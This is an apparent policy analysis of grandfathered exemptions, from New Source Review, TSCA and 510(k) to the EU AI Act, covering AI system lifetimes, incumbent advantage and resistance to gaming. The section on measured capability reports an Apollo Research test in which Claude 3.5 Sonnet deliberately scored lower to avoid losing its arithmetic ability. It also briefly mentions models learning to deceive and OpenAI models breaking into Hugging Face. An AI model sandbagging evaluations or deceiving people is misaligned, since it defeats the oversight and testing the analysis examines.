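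Capital spending fell, but operating and maintenance spending barely changed, and fuel efficiency did not get worse. A later version of the study, *Enforcement of Vintage Differentiated Regulations*, again found less investment at vulnerable plants and no discernible effect on emissions. John List and colleagues similarly found that factories in New York State in the 1980s were less likely to make modifications in areas where the rules were strictest, but that the rules had little effect on closures.

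Owners avoided some investments, but the damage that the industry had predicted did not appear in plant performance. However, strict enforcement did not last long, and a plant that skips an upgrade may not fall behind until years later. Bialek and colleagues also mention research by Nathaniel Keohane and others, who found that plants cut their emissions when a lawsuit became likely.

The National Research Council concluded in 2006 that nobody could yet measure the effects of the 2002 and 2003 rule changes with reasonable confidence. Researchers would need data on projects that companies considered but dropped, which companies rarely publish. The council also warned against relying on anecdotes, since firms that want weaker rules have a reason to exaggerate their difficulties.

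### The 62,000 existing chemicals

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 required companies to notify the EPA at least 90 days before making a new chemical. About 62,000 chemicals already in use could stay on the market without review. To restrict one of them, the EPA had to show that the chemical posed an unreasonable risk and choose the least burdensome way to address that risk.

The EPA's attempt to ban asbestos showed how hard that was. The agency spent ten years preparing a ban on most asbestos products and issued it in 1989. Two years later, a federal appeals court overturned most of the ban, partly because the EPA had not shown that milder measures would be inadequate. By 2009, the EPA had required testing of only about 200 of the original 62,000 chemicals and restricted five, according to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies. It did not ban another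 existing chemical under the same provision until 2019.

In January 2014, a storage tank in West Virginia leaked a coal-cleaning chemical called MCHM into a river, and about 300,000 people were told not to drink their tap water. MCHM was one of the exempt chemicals, and health officials had very little data to help them decide what amount was safe.

The exemption for existing chemicals probably discouraged replacement less than New Source Review did. The 1976 law did not require safety tests for new chemicals either, so the extra cost of introducing one was usually modest. The harm came mainly from leaving the old chemicals unexamined.

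In 2016, Congress amended the law with broad bipartisan support. The EPA must now sort existing chemicals by priority and evaluate the high-priority ones. It decides whether a risk is unreasonable without considering cost, and it no longer has to choose the least burdensome remedy. An evaluation should take no more than three and a half years. If the agency finds an unreasonable risk, it must normally issue a rule within two more years. The amendment also bars companies from making new chemicals until the EPA has reached a decision on their safety.

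The reform ended the exemption in law, but the backlog remains. The EPA asked companies which chemicals they still used, and by 2019 it had narrowed its list from about 86,000 chemicals to 41,000 active ones. The law requires at least 20 evaluations to be under way at any time. If the agency finished 20 every three years, it would need about 6,000 years to evaluate all the active chemicals. Most will never need a full evaluation, but the agency has been slow even with the urgent ones. It missed most of its early deadlines, and by the end of 2024 it had issued final restrictions on five of the first ten chemicals it evaluated. One of the five was the type of asbestos still imported into the United States.

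### Medical devices that resemble older ones

Congress began to regulate medical devices comprehensively in May 1976. It let existing devices stay on sale and also allowed new ones that were "substantially equivalent" to a device already on the market. A company using this route, called 510(k) after a section of the law, compares its device with an earlier one, the predicate. Both must have the same intended use. If the new device uses different technology, the company must show that the device is as safe and effective as the predicate, and the technology must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness.

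A power plant's exemption ends when the plant closes, but a medical device's status can extend to later devices. A device from 1976 can serve as the predicate for one from 1985, which can then serve as the predicate for another, even if nobody tested the first one in a clinical trial. The Supreme Court noted in 1996 that the FDA spent an average of about 20 hours on a 510(k) review and 1,200 hours on a full approval.

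High-risk devices were supposed to use this route only until the FDA called for full applications. Decades later, the agency was still clearing some of them by comparing them to earlier devices, including certain hip implants in which metal rubs on metal. DePuy recalled one of these, the ASR, in 2010 because too many needed replacement. By then, surgeons had put about 93,000 of them into patients. Brent Ardaugh, Stephen Graves and Rita Redberg traced the ancestry of the American version through 95 earlier devices, some from before 1976. The FDA required full applications for metal-on-metal hips in 2016, 40 years after the law passed.

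The evidence on recalls is more mixed than this case suggests. Diana Zuckerman, Paul Brown and Steven Nissen examined the 113 most serious recalls from 2005 to 2009 and found that 71 percent involved devices cleared through 510(k). But the great majority of devices the FDA reviews go through 510(k), so that share is weak evidence about the risk of each one. Jonathan Dubin and colleagues found that, among devices that reached the market between 2008 and 2017, those with full approval were almost three times as likely to be recalled as those cleared through 510(k). Full approval is meant for riskier devices, which the FDA also watches more closely, so this doesn't show that full approval makes devices less safe.

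A comparison within the 510(k) route avoids much of that problem. Kushal Kadakia and colleagues reported in 2023 that devices were about six times as likely to have the most serious kind of recall if their predicates had had one. The law allows a company to cite a recalled predicate. The type of device may explain some of the difference, since certain kinds of pump or ventilator fail more often whoever makes them, but design flaws can evidently pass from one generation to the next.

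By mid-2025, the FDA had listed more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices, and well over 90 percent of them had come through the same 510(k) route. A typical example is software that marks suspicious areas on a scan. Urs Muehlematter, Christian Bluethgen and Kerstin Vokinger studied AI devices cleared between 2019 and 2021 and found that more than a third had an immediate predicate without AI. In radiology, the software's task often changed along the chain of predicates. The researchers considered this a safety concern, because comparing a new program with one that does a different job gives little evidence about the new one. They also found few recalls so far that might have involved the AI itself.

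A 2025 study by Tinglong Dai and colleagues covered 950 AI devices and linked 60 of them to 182 recalls. About 43 percent of those recalls came within a year of authorisation. Devices for which the researchers found no clinical validation had more recalls. These figures do not isolate the effect of the 510(k) route, because nearly all the devices used it and no comparable group did not. The FDA can demand clinical data during a 510(k) review.

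In 2011, at the FDA's request for advice, the Institute of Medicine recommended replacing the route because comparing new devices with old ones could not establish that the new ones were safe. The FDA kept the route, which manufacturers of thousands of products depended on by then. Most of those products had caused no known problems.

### What made an exemption last

Congress relied on existing cars and power plants wearing out to end their exemptions. This worked for cars, which owners eventually scrap, but worked poorly for boilers, because companies could replace them part by part. It could never have worked for chemicals, which don't wear out. The 510(k) route for medical devices grew, since each newly cleared device could become a predicate for the next.

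Exemptions also lasted when a regulator had to act before they could end. The EPA had to build a case against each old chemical, and the FDA had to call for applications for each type of high-risk device. Both agencies had limited staff, and for years companies faced no consequences if the agencies did not act. In 2006 the European Union shifted this burden to companies for chemicals. About 100,000 substances on its market before September 1981 had escaped the rules for new ones. The new REACH regulation required companies to register the old substances they still made or imported in significant quantities. The deadline was 2010, 2013 or 2018, depending mainly on the amount, and companies could not sell an unregistered substance after its deadline. By 2018 they had registered more than 20,000, although many files lacked required safety data.

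The American power industry never had such a deadline under New Source Review. Varadarajan's *Billboards and Big Utilities* describes two Senate bills of 1998 that would have ended the exemption, one of them within ten years. Neither passed. Rules adopted after the exemption reduced its value by covering plants of any age. The sulphur trading programme that Congress created in 1990 required old and new plants to have a permit for every ton they emitted. A 2012 limit on mercury also covered old plants, and many closed in the following years, when they were also losing customers to cheap natural gas. The National Research Council's modelling suggests that New Source Review has little effect on the national total under a tight enough cap on emissions, because an increase at one plant requires a cut at another.

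The sulphur programme also treated owners of old plants generously without giving them a reason to keep the plants open. The government gave them free permits based on how much fuel their plants had burned between 1985 and 1987, and they kept receiving the permits even after closing a plant. In the machine example, suppose the compliance cost of 10 applies to both machines, and the owner of the old one receives permits worth 10 a year whatever it does. The owner replaces the old machine, because the new one costs 105 and the old one would cost 110. Selling the permits reduces the owner's cost to 95, which is less than the 100 it would have paid under an exemption.

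Chemical companies gave up their exemption partly because they wanted one national system instead of many different state ones. States had begun to restrict chemicals on their own, and the 2016 law limited their power to do so in exchange for federal review of the chemicals companies already sold.

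## Whether exempt AI systems stay in use and favour incumbents

In 1977, Congress expected old power plants to close on their own, but many ran for another forty years. The same expectation sounds more reasonable for AI, because developers replace their leading models every year or two. If old AI systems disappear that quickly, Early's permanent exemption will matter little.

Critics of such exemptions tend to claim that exempt systems stay in use, that they are riskier than the systems the law covers, and that they stay in use because they are exempt. Each claim needs its own evidence, since one can be true without the others. An old credit model may run for twenty years because it works, not because it is exempt, and a dangerous chatbot may go out of use within a year even if it is exempt.

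### Language models that developers host

Most businesses use the leading language models over the internet. The models run on computers that the developer or a cloud company controls, so customers normally lose access when the developer withdraws a model.

Developers withdraw models quickly. Anthropic retired Claude 3.7 Sonnet exactly 12 months after the date in its name, and Claude 3 Haiku 25 months after the date in its name, according to the company's *Model deprecations*. OpenAI will shut down GPT-5 on 11 December 2026, after 16 months, and GPT-4o mini in January 2027, after almost 30. In 2025, Google's *Model versions and lifecycle* listed a planned life of one year for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

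At this pace, few hosted models will last until the EU's transition period for general-purpose models ends in August 2027. By mid-June 2026, Anthropic's own platforms no longer offered any Claude model released before the cut-off of 2 August 2025. Amazon and Google set their own retirement dates for some of the copies they host, so a few may last longer. Anthropic also preserves the models it retires and hopes to make them publicly available again, but any that returned after August 2027 would have to comply with the rules.

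Customers sometimes resist a model's retirement. VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* describes a campaign by users to keep GPT-4o. One critic argued that the model tended to flatter users and reinforce their delusions, and that the campaign was evidence of the problem. OpenAI is keeping two versions available to developers until January 2027. Demand can therefore delay the retirement of a model that some people consider unsafe, but so far only by months.

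A program built on a hosted model may outlast the model. Suppose Early's program runs on a model released in November 2027. If that model lasts 12 to 30 months, Early will have to replace it between November 2028 and May 2030, which will probably end the program's exemption. OpenAI offers some customers dedicated capacity so they can keep using a model after its shutdown date, which could delay the replacement.

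### Systems built for one job

Many high-risk systems don't use a language model. A bank can train a small statistical model on its own loan records and run it for as long as it likes. Nobody appears to have published systematic figures on how long such systems stay in use, but individual cases show that some last much longer than any chatbot.

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which buy a large share of American mortgages, had relied on the same FICO credit scores for nearly twenty years when the US housing finance regulator approved replacements in 2022. Lenders were still using the old scores three years later, because replacing them meant changing systems across the whole industry. It's debatable whether such a simple score would count as AI under the EU AI Act, but more complex credit models have to fit into the same systems, which are slow to change.

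Medicine has a similar case. In 1998, the FDA approved the first program that marks suspicious areas on mammograms, and by 2016 more than 90 percent of American digital mammography centres used such software. Constance Lehman and colleagues had reported in 2015 that it did not help. In scans from 2003 to 2009, radiologists detected 85 percent of cancers with the software and 87 percent without it. Manufacturers updated their programs, so any single version may not have stayed in use from 1998 to 2016.

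Public authorities in Europe have also run screening programs for years. Since about 2010, France's family benefits agency has used several versions of a statistical model to choose households for checks. Two other programs ended because of lawsuits, not because the software had become obsolete. The Dutch government introduced SyRI, a system for detecting welfare fraud, in 2014, and a court stopped it in 2020. Britain's Home Office used a program to sort visa applications for about five years, then withdrew it in 2020 in the face of a legal challenge.

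The evidence is most limited for hiring. New York City requires employers that use automated hiring tools to publish a bias audit and the date they began using the tool. These dates should let researchers measure how long such tools stay in use, but Lucas Wright and colleagues found only 18 audits when they checked 391 employers' websites.

The EU's border and police databases last longest. The Schengen Information System, which holds alerts on wanted and missing people, opened in 1995 and ran for 18 years before a second version replaced it. Eurodac, the database of asylum seekers' fingerprints, has operated since 2003 and the Visa Information System since 2011. Their components change more often, and an AI component could be replaced several times during one database's life. Even so, the EU's decision to set a 2030 deadline for these components looks sensible, because nobody could count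 on them being retired soon.

| Type of system | Life in known cases | What ended it, or could |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted language models | Mostly 1 to 2.5 years | The developer shuts the model down |
| American mortgage credit scores | More than 20 years | The industry agrees on a replacement |
| Mammogram-marking software | Nearly 20 years, in successive versions | Newer software |
| European benefits and visa screening | 5 to 16 years, some in successive versions | Often a lawsuit |
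| EU border and police databases | 15 years or more | New legislation |
| Downloaded open-weight models | No fixed limit | The user stops running the copy |

These cases don't show how long a typical high-risk system stays in use, because long-lived and controversial systems attract the most attention. But they do show that some AI systems last long enough for exemptions to matter. Hosted language models are generally replaced too quickly for that, and most have a deadline to comply in the EU anyway. Purpose-built systems are the least likely to be replaced that quickly, and many of them qualify for the permanent exemption.

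### Open-weight models

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers set during training, so that anyone can download and run the model. The developer cannot shut down those copies. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) notes that a downloaded model can remain in use even if the developer changes the terms for newer versions.

In 2023, a member of a campaign group that wanted the US government to license frontier AI promised that the group's proposal would exempt existing open models. He agreed that recalling them was impractical and said the group only wanted to prevent the release of more capable ones. The exemption would have conceded little at the time. The largest version of Meta's Llama 2, one of the best open models that year, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 2 trillion tokens. Its training took about 8 × 10^23 operations, less than a tenth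 of today's EU threshold.

The same promise would cover far more dangerous models today. A November report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on China describes one such model from the Chinese company Zhipu. An American developer found that the model could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model deemed too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Anyone can remove the Chinese model's safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

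The report's two Republican chairmen warn that removing Chinese models from American businesses could take several years and cost billions of dollars, according to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026). They base this warning on the replacement of telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE, for which Congress eventually set up a $5 billion programme. For AI models, they write only that replacement "can take months of work".

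Evidence from the companies investigated also suggests that replacing a model can take months. DoorDash, the food delivery company, had deployed 25 families of Chinese models and spent at least $5,000 on computing and operating costs for each. IANS reports that DoorDash expected to need six months to replace one model embedded in a larger system, but could switch models almost immediately for most other uses.

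Finding the models can be harder, because users can rename a model, adapt it and build it into other products. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its flagship model on one from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and the public learned this only after an independent developer identified the underlying model. The chairmen therefore propose an "AI bill of materials" so that buyers would know which models a product contains.

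A later law can't delete copies of an old open model from private computers, but it could require websites to stop distributing the model, forbid cloud companies from running it, or keep it out of government contracts, as the chairmen recommend for Chinese models. The difficulty of recalling a model is a good reason not to require the recall of every copy, but it doesn't justify exempting a hosting site or a large company that could easily comply.

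Criminals will ignore such rules. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency said attacks had become cheaper largely because attackers could combine widely available hacking tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to hosted ones. It also judged that the weaknesses they exploited were not new and that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. These attackers don't depend on a legal exemption, so ending one would affect them only if it made models harder to obtain.

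### Whether exempt systems are riskier

No study appears to compare exempt AI systems with covered ones. Such a comparison is not yet possible for high-risk systems in the EU, because the rules for them start in December 2027 at the earliest. The evidence suggests that whether exempt systems stay in use and favour incumbents depends on the kind of harm.

Newer models are generally more dangerous when deliberately misused because they can do more. Zhipu's model is better at building attack tools than Llama 2, so a law that exempts the older model and covers the newer one at least covers the greater risk. A law that exempts every open model released before 2027 would do much worse, because it would exempt the more capable models too.

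An older system used in hiring, lending or medicine may well be less accurate or more biased than its successor, but nobody has shown that this is usually so, and a new hiring program can be worse than an old one. The best reason to expect programs covered by the EU's rules to be safer is that their makers have to test for bias and manage risks, but this assumes that those requirements work.

Old systems also face new attacks. In another article by Martin, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, the head of the NCSC warns that attackers can now find and exploit long-tolerated weaknesses on a vast scale. He was speaking about information technology in general, but his warning supports the concern of the EU's data-protection bodies that a program can become less secure without changing. The danger is greatest if its maker no longer fixes security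 flaws.

### Whether the exemption keeps systems in use

Systems often stay in use for reasons other than the law. American mortgage lenders kept the old FICO scores because the whole industry depended on them. Medicare, the public health insurer for older Americans, paid clinics extra to use mammogram-marking software, and GPT-4o's users were fond of it. None of these systems needed an exemption to stay in use, so an exempt system still running in 2035 would not prove that the exemption was responsible.

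The exemption makes a difference only if the owner would otherwise have replaced or redesigned the system, as in the machine example, or withdrawn it because of the cost of compliance. Researchers could isolate that effect for power plants because they had decades of records on both exempt and covered boilers. They don't yet have such records for AI, so the case for a similar effect rests on the economic incentive and the analogy with power plants.

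The EU has unintentionally created a good test of whether exemptions keep old AI systems in use. Similar programs sold to private employers and public authorities before December 2027 will both be exempt at first, but those designed for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Suppose researchers follow 100 of each and find that 70 of the private programs are still running unchanged in 2031, compared with 40 of the public ones. Other differences between the two groups could account for some of the 30-point gap. But if 80 of the private programs and 85 of the public ones had still been running unchanged in 2029, before the deadline had much effect, those differences would be unlikely to explain it.

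Such a study would need records of when each program was first sold and when its maker changed it. The Act's register may omit exempt systems, so researchers might have to collect these records from employers and software companies.

### When the exemption favours incumbents

Exempt companies avoid a cost that their later competitors must pay, but estimates of that cost vary widely. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) cites its original impact assessment, which put the theoretical maximum at about €10,000 for a company that already follows standard business procedures. Verification would add €3,000 to €7,500 for some systems. The document also states that no reliable calculations were available because most of the Act had not yet taken effect.

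appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?* quotes a much higher figure from a study that supported the same impact assessment. A company with 50 employees would spend €216,000 to €319,000 in the first year to set up and maintain compliance for one product.

Much of the difference in compliance costs between companies depends on whether they already have a quality management system, the set of procedures a company uses to control how it designs and checks its products. The think tank CEPS (2021) estimated that a new one would cost €193,000 to €330,000, plus €71,400 a year. A company that already has one avoids most of this cost, and a company that builds one for its first product pays less for the next.

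An established company can therefore have an advantage even without an exemption. Suppose compliance costs Late €300,000 because it has to start from nothing, but would cost Early only €15,000 because Early already sells regulated medical software. Early's advantage is €300,000 with the exemption and would be €285,000 without it, so the exemption accounts for only a twentieth of the advantage. If Early also lacked a quality management system, the exemption would account for the whole advantage.

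Ending an exemption would not by itself make a costly law neutral between large and small companies. The EU's data-protection law, the GDPR, covered existing and new services alike from May 2018, yet Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that the market for website technology was 17 percent more concentrated a week later. Websites had dropped many of their smaller suppliers. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues found that launches of new apps in Google's store fell by half.

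The effect on price also depends on the number of customers. If Late sells its program to 50 employers, a first-year cost of €300,000 comes to €6,000 per employer. With 5,000 employers it comes to €60 each, which would hardly affect the price. A large company entering a new market can absorb the cost much more easily than a start-up.

The Act also imposes duties on Late's customers, but apparently not on Early's, so Early's program can be cheaper to use even if both companies charge the same price. Some employers may still prefer Late's program because its conformity assessment gives them some protection if an applicant complains.

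Early loses its advantage if competition forces it to redesign the program, or if its customers insist on full compliance. The exemption applies to a product, not a company, so a start-up with a finished product in November 2027 is exempt, while a large company that launches a rival product the following year is not. But a start-up is likely to change its product sooner, so the exemption probably lasts longest for established companies with stable products.

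Unfinished technical standards raised the expected costs. In a Commission survey of companies that had pledged to follow the Act early, a fifth of those who answered the question expected compliance to cost at least 80 percent more without standards. On that estimate, Late's €300,000 would become at least €540,000. But the survey had only 44 responses, and the standards may be ready before the postponed rules start. Eunews (2025) reports that the Commission also proposed extending the lighter duties for small businesses to somewhat larger ones, and expected this to save at least €225 million a year. Such relief helps new companies directly, while a later cut-off only helps those that launch in time.

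The number of companies these costs affect is also uncertain. The Commission assumed that 5 to 15 percent of AI applications would be high-risk. The appliedAI Institute tried to classify 628 German AI start-ups with the help of a language model and legal reviewers. Of the 559 it could classify, 142, or 25.4 percent, had at least one high-risk use. The institute concluded that the Commission's estimate did not apply to German start-ups.

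The two figures aren't directly comparable, however, because the institute classified each company by its riskiest use, while the Commission counted applications. The 628 start-ups had 2,451 uses, almost four each. If each high-risk start-up had only one high-risk use, those uses would make up about 6 percent of the total, which is within the Commission's range. The true share could be higher, but the study doesn't contradict the Commission's estimate. It also shows that the burden falls unevenly, since high-risk start-ups were concentrated in fields such as health, transport and human resources.

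If investors expected the Act to weaken companies that sell high-risk systems, those companies might already find it harder to raise money. The institute found no difference in private funding between risk classes, but cautioned that this finding is purely descriptive. It also did not compare start-ups that already had products on sale with those that would have to launch after the cut-off.

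## Which ways of drawing the line resist gaming

Early could escape the EU's high-risk rules without treating applicants any better. It could sell one copy to a friendly employer just before the cut-off date, spread a redesign over twenty small updates, or market the program as general office software. Each trick works because the rule depends on something Early can easily change. England had the same problem in 1696, when it began to tax houses by their number of windows. Inspectors could count the windows from the street, but owners could lower their tax by bricking some up.

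Four questions help to compare the criteria a law might use:

- How much does it cost a company to change its result without reducing the risk?
- How closely does the criterion follow the risk?
- Can an outsider check it?
- Will it still separate the right systems in ten years?

The ratings below are judgements, and "good" is always the better result for the regulator.

| Criterion | Costly to change | Follows the risk | Outsiders can check it | Stays current |
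|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of placement | Poor before the cut-off, good after | Poor | Good | Fair |
| Sameness of model | Poor | Poor | Fair | Poor |
| Extent of design change | Fair | Fair | Poor | Good |
| Training compute | Fair | Fair | Fair | Poor |
| Measured capability | Fair | Good | Fair | Fair |
| Intended purpose | Poor | Fair | Fair | Good |
| Developer size or spending | Good | Fair | Good | Fair |
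| Context of use | Good | Good for hiring, poor for frontier models | Poor | Good |

### Dates, versions and design changes

Before the cut-off, a company with a finished product can get an early date by signing one contract, but afterwards it would have to forge an invoice to get one. The date doesn't indicate how dangerous a system is, as Early's and Late's identical programs illustrate. It rates only fair for staying current because the usual reason for using it, that companies need time to prepare, weakens every year.

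Internal use makes the date harder to establish. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns that the AI Act may cover general-purpose models that a company never releases. A developer could use that argument to claim that its model was already on the market in July 2025, when only its own staff used it. For general-purpose models, such a claim would delay compliance until August 2027 at most.

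The test for whether a system is still the one that was exempted can be strict or loose. Under a strict test, an inspector could compare hashes, short codes calculated from a file that change if anyone alters a single character. But then correcting a spelling mistake on a button would end the exemption. Under a loose test, such as "type and model", a company could make large changes and keep its exemption by keeping the old name. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, doubt that legislators can define a new model well, because developers also make models by fine-tuning and combining existing ones.

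Measuring how much a system has changed is an improvement, because a major redesign is more likely than a bug fix to alter the system's behaviour. To evade the test, a company must split up the redesign or move it into prompts, which takes some effort. The test also stays current because it compares the system with its own earlier version. Its weakness is that nobody can verify the extent of the change if the old version wasn't kept.

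### Compute and measured capability

A developer can avoid a compute threshold by stopping training just below it or by distilling a larger model, but both take planning and may reduce performance somewhat. Bullock and colleagues (2024), in *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, point out that compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. A compute threshold can therefore easily fail to track risk. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* still recommends compute as a first filter, partly because regulators can verify it after training, but only if further scrutiny follows and someone updates the threshold.

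Drawing the line by measured capability follows the risk most closely, because a law can specify the dangerous ability itself. The UN group on autonomous weapons preferred capability to purpose for a similar reason. But a capability test works only if the developer runs it honestly and the model performs as well as it can.

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that if discovering a dangerous property brings a model under the law, companies have a reason not to look for it. Companies may also cheat on tests. Between 2009 and 2015, Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that recognised official emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them.

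The model itself may also underperform. In December 2024, Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, gave models a goal that required mathematics. It let them find a document saying that developers would remove their arithmetic ability if they scored high on an upcoming test. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 99 percent to about a third. Training a model briefly on the task before testing it often brings out hidden skill, but testers need deep access to the model to do this. A low score on an ordinary test is therefore weak evidence that a model deserves an exemption.

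### Purpose, developer and use

A provider can sometimes change a system's intended purpose just by rewriting its manual. The European Union's 2026 regulation gives providers another opportunity to avoid the rules by narrowing the definition of a safety component. A component has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, but not if it serves only convenience or efficiency. However, the definition also includes any component whose failure would endanger people or property, so a lift manufacturer can't avoid the rules by describing its door sensor as a convenience.

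A developer's size is more expensive to change, but companies do respond to size rules. In France, where many labour duties start at 50 employees, researchers found more than twice as many manufacturers with 49 employees as with 50. Some had probably stayed small and others under-reported their staff. An AI developer that spends billions on computing would find either harder, since its suppliers and investors also have records. Size rates only fair on risk because a small company can release a dangerous model.

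An employer that uses AI to rank applicants can't stop doing so without giving up the ranking, but it can dispute how much the ranking matters. New York City's bias-audit rule covers a hiring tool only if its output outweighs other criteria or overrules a person's conclusion, so an employer can say that its recruiters merely consider the score. The city has little chance of checking such claims across thousands of employers.

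A broad definition of use creates the opposite problem. Ball and Ramakrishnan examine a 2025 Texas bill that could have required an employer to write an impact assessment for advertising a job on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. They also argue that rules on use come too late for some frontier risks. If a model learns during training to deceive people, its users cannot detect or correct this.

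### End dates and registers

Giving every exemption an end date reduces the reward for gaming the most. If compliance costs Early €300,000 once, a permanent exemption saves it the whole amount. If Early must instead comply by August 2030, it only delays the payment by 32 months, which is worth about €37,000 at 5 percent interest. Early also avoids the running costs during that time, but it has much less incentive to rush a launch than under a permanent exemption.

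The weakness is that legislators can move the date. Owners of exempt systems will lobby hardest just before the deadline, and the EU has already postponed its high-risk rules once. Some systems' makers will also no longer exist to bring them into compliance, so their users would need help or would have to switch to other systems.

A register of exempt systems would provide the missing baseline. Before the cut-off, each company would file a description of its product, a copy or hash of the software, and test results. Registration should be a condition of the exemption, so that a company that doesn't register loses it and inspectors don't have to search for unregistered products.

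Easy registration encourages companies to file for everything. In 2008, companies could get extra time to register old chemicals under REACH by submitting a short, free notice. About 65,000 companies filed 2.7 million notices covering roughly 140,000 substances, many times the number of substances they eventually registered. Requiring a working product and real customers would discourage speculative filings, but it would also mean more paperwork for honest companies.

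### Counting the whole change

A rule can count small changes together by comparing each version with the version in use on the cut-off date, rather than with the previous one. The authority would then see the total effect of Early's monthly retraining. The authority must run both versions on the same applications, because otherwise Early could blame a fall in older applicants' shortlisting rate on a change in who applied. Someone must also decide how much change to allow, and companies will make changes up to that limit.

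The same principle applies to compute. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes counting all the compute a developer uses on a project, including compute used on abandoned versions and to train a teacher model. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has recommended leaving out abandoned versions.

This choice can change a model's status. The student model in the earlier distillation example took 2.6 × 10^24 operations to train, which is below the EU threshold. If its teacher took 3.6 × 10^25, counting the whole project gives 3.9 × 10^25, well above the threshold.

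Casper and colleagues make an exception for open models that a developer gets free from others, because those models' history is often impossible to trace. To prevent abuse, they suggest counting a developer's own open releases from the previous six months. A developer could still publish its teacher model, wait seven months and then train the student, but it would hurt itself by giving competitors a valuable model.

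Another proposal is to set separate thresholds for cost and compute, with either one enough to bring a model under the rules. Human-written data is expensive but needs no compute, while machine-written data is cheap but needs compute, so a developer can lower one number by raising the other. If a law covers only models that exceed both thresholds, as New York's original law did, a developer can escape it by staying below one of them.

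### Anti-avoidance clauses and gradual duties

An anti-avoidance clause lets an authority ignore a step that a company takes mainly to escape a rule. EU tax law has had one since 2016. It requires member states to disregard an arrangement that is not genuine if a main purpose is to gain a tax advantage that defeats the law's aim. A similar clause in an AI law could cancel an exemption based on a sham sale to a subsidiary.

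Such a clause is useful against tricks that drafters did not foresee, but the authority has to prove why a company acted as it did. Early can say that it launched in November because customers wanted the program, which may be true. Honest companies also can't be sure how an official will later interpret their plans.

Duties that increase gradually with compute would reduce the reward for staying just below a threshold. If crossing a single threshold costs a developer €1 million, it may give up performance worth up to €1 million to stay below. With ten thresholds that each add €100,000, it has no reason to give up more than €100,000 at any one of them. However, regulators would have to police ten thresholds instead of one. Some duties, such as conformity assessments, also can't be divided, because completing only part of one would protect nobody.

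### Powers to designate models and amend thresholds

Under the current text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, the Commission can designate a general-purpose model below the EU's compute threshold of 10^25 operations as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists.

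The criteria in Annex XIII include a model's size, training data, test results, autonomy and access to tools. Under the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a model is also presumed to have a high impact on the EU's market once at least 10,000 registered business users there have access to it. According to European Commission guidance on AI agents, autonomy or tool use can be decisive. The Commission could therefore designate a small distilled model that runs capable agents, even though its training compute is low.

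According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a provider can ask for reassessment six months after designation but must give new and detailed reasons. The Commission must also publish a list of models with systemic risk. It is unclear whether the Commission has yet used its power to designate a model below the threshold.

Designation makes it much less useful to stop training at 9.9 × 10^24 operations, but only if officials know about the model and have time to examine it. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff when it gained the power to demand access to models in August 2026. A month earlier, OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. Gao (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead negotiator on the Act, complained that the EU had learned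 of the break-in from a company blog post.

The European Commission must also amend the threshold when better algorithms or hardware make this necessary. Under its *Recital 111*, thresholds should be "strong predictors" of a model's capabilities and systemic risk. But the Commission can raise the threshold as well as lower it, and companies will argue for a higher one.

In *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, Maldonado wants Congress to have a federal standards centre develop a capability-based definition and update it regularly. She notes that California's SB 53 requires only an annual reassessment of its definition. An agency can change a numerical threshold faster than a legislature can, but Bullock and colleagues warn that American courts now defer less to agencies, so a company might persuade a judge to overturn the change.

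### Thresholds that move with the largest model

Legislators could also define the threshold relative to the largest training run so far. A rule might cover every model that used at least a tenth as much compute as the record holder. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecast how many models such a rule would cover, in four steps:

1. Estimate total AI computing. The forecast used annual growth of about 4.1-fold, giving one estimate of 3.4-fold three times as much weight as another of 6.3-fold.
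2. Assign 40 percent of it to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent in 2027 and 2028.
3. Divide the training compute among models of different sizes. From 2017 to 2023, each tenfold increase in size came with roughly ten times as much compute in total.
4. Assume that the year's largest model uses between 5 and 50 percent of the training compute, then fill each size class with randomly chosen models until its share runs out.

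The researchers repeated the calculation 1,000 times with different values. The table gives the median number of new models each year. For the fixed thresholds, the figures are approximate because they are differences between consecutive years' median totals.

| Year | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 | At least a tenth of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 22 | 7 | 14 |
| 2026 | 32 | 17 | 15 |
| 2027 | 40 | 23 | 16 |
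| 2028 | 48 | 34 | 15 |

In the forecast, the relative threshold covers about 15 new models every year, while the fixed thresholds cover more each year. The 90 percent range for the relative threshold is wide, at 6 to 35 models. The steady count also follows largely from the method, because growth in total computing cancels out if the largest model takes a similar share of the total each year and the rest keep the same pattern. The forecast matched the counts for 2020 to 2023, but the researchers had used data from those years to build it.

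A steady number of covered models suits a small regulator. If the Commission's 36 evaluators examined every newly covered model in 2028, there would be more than two evaluators per model with the relative threshold and fewer than one with the 10^25 threshold.

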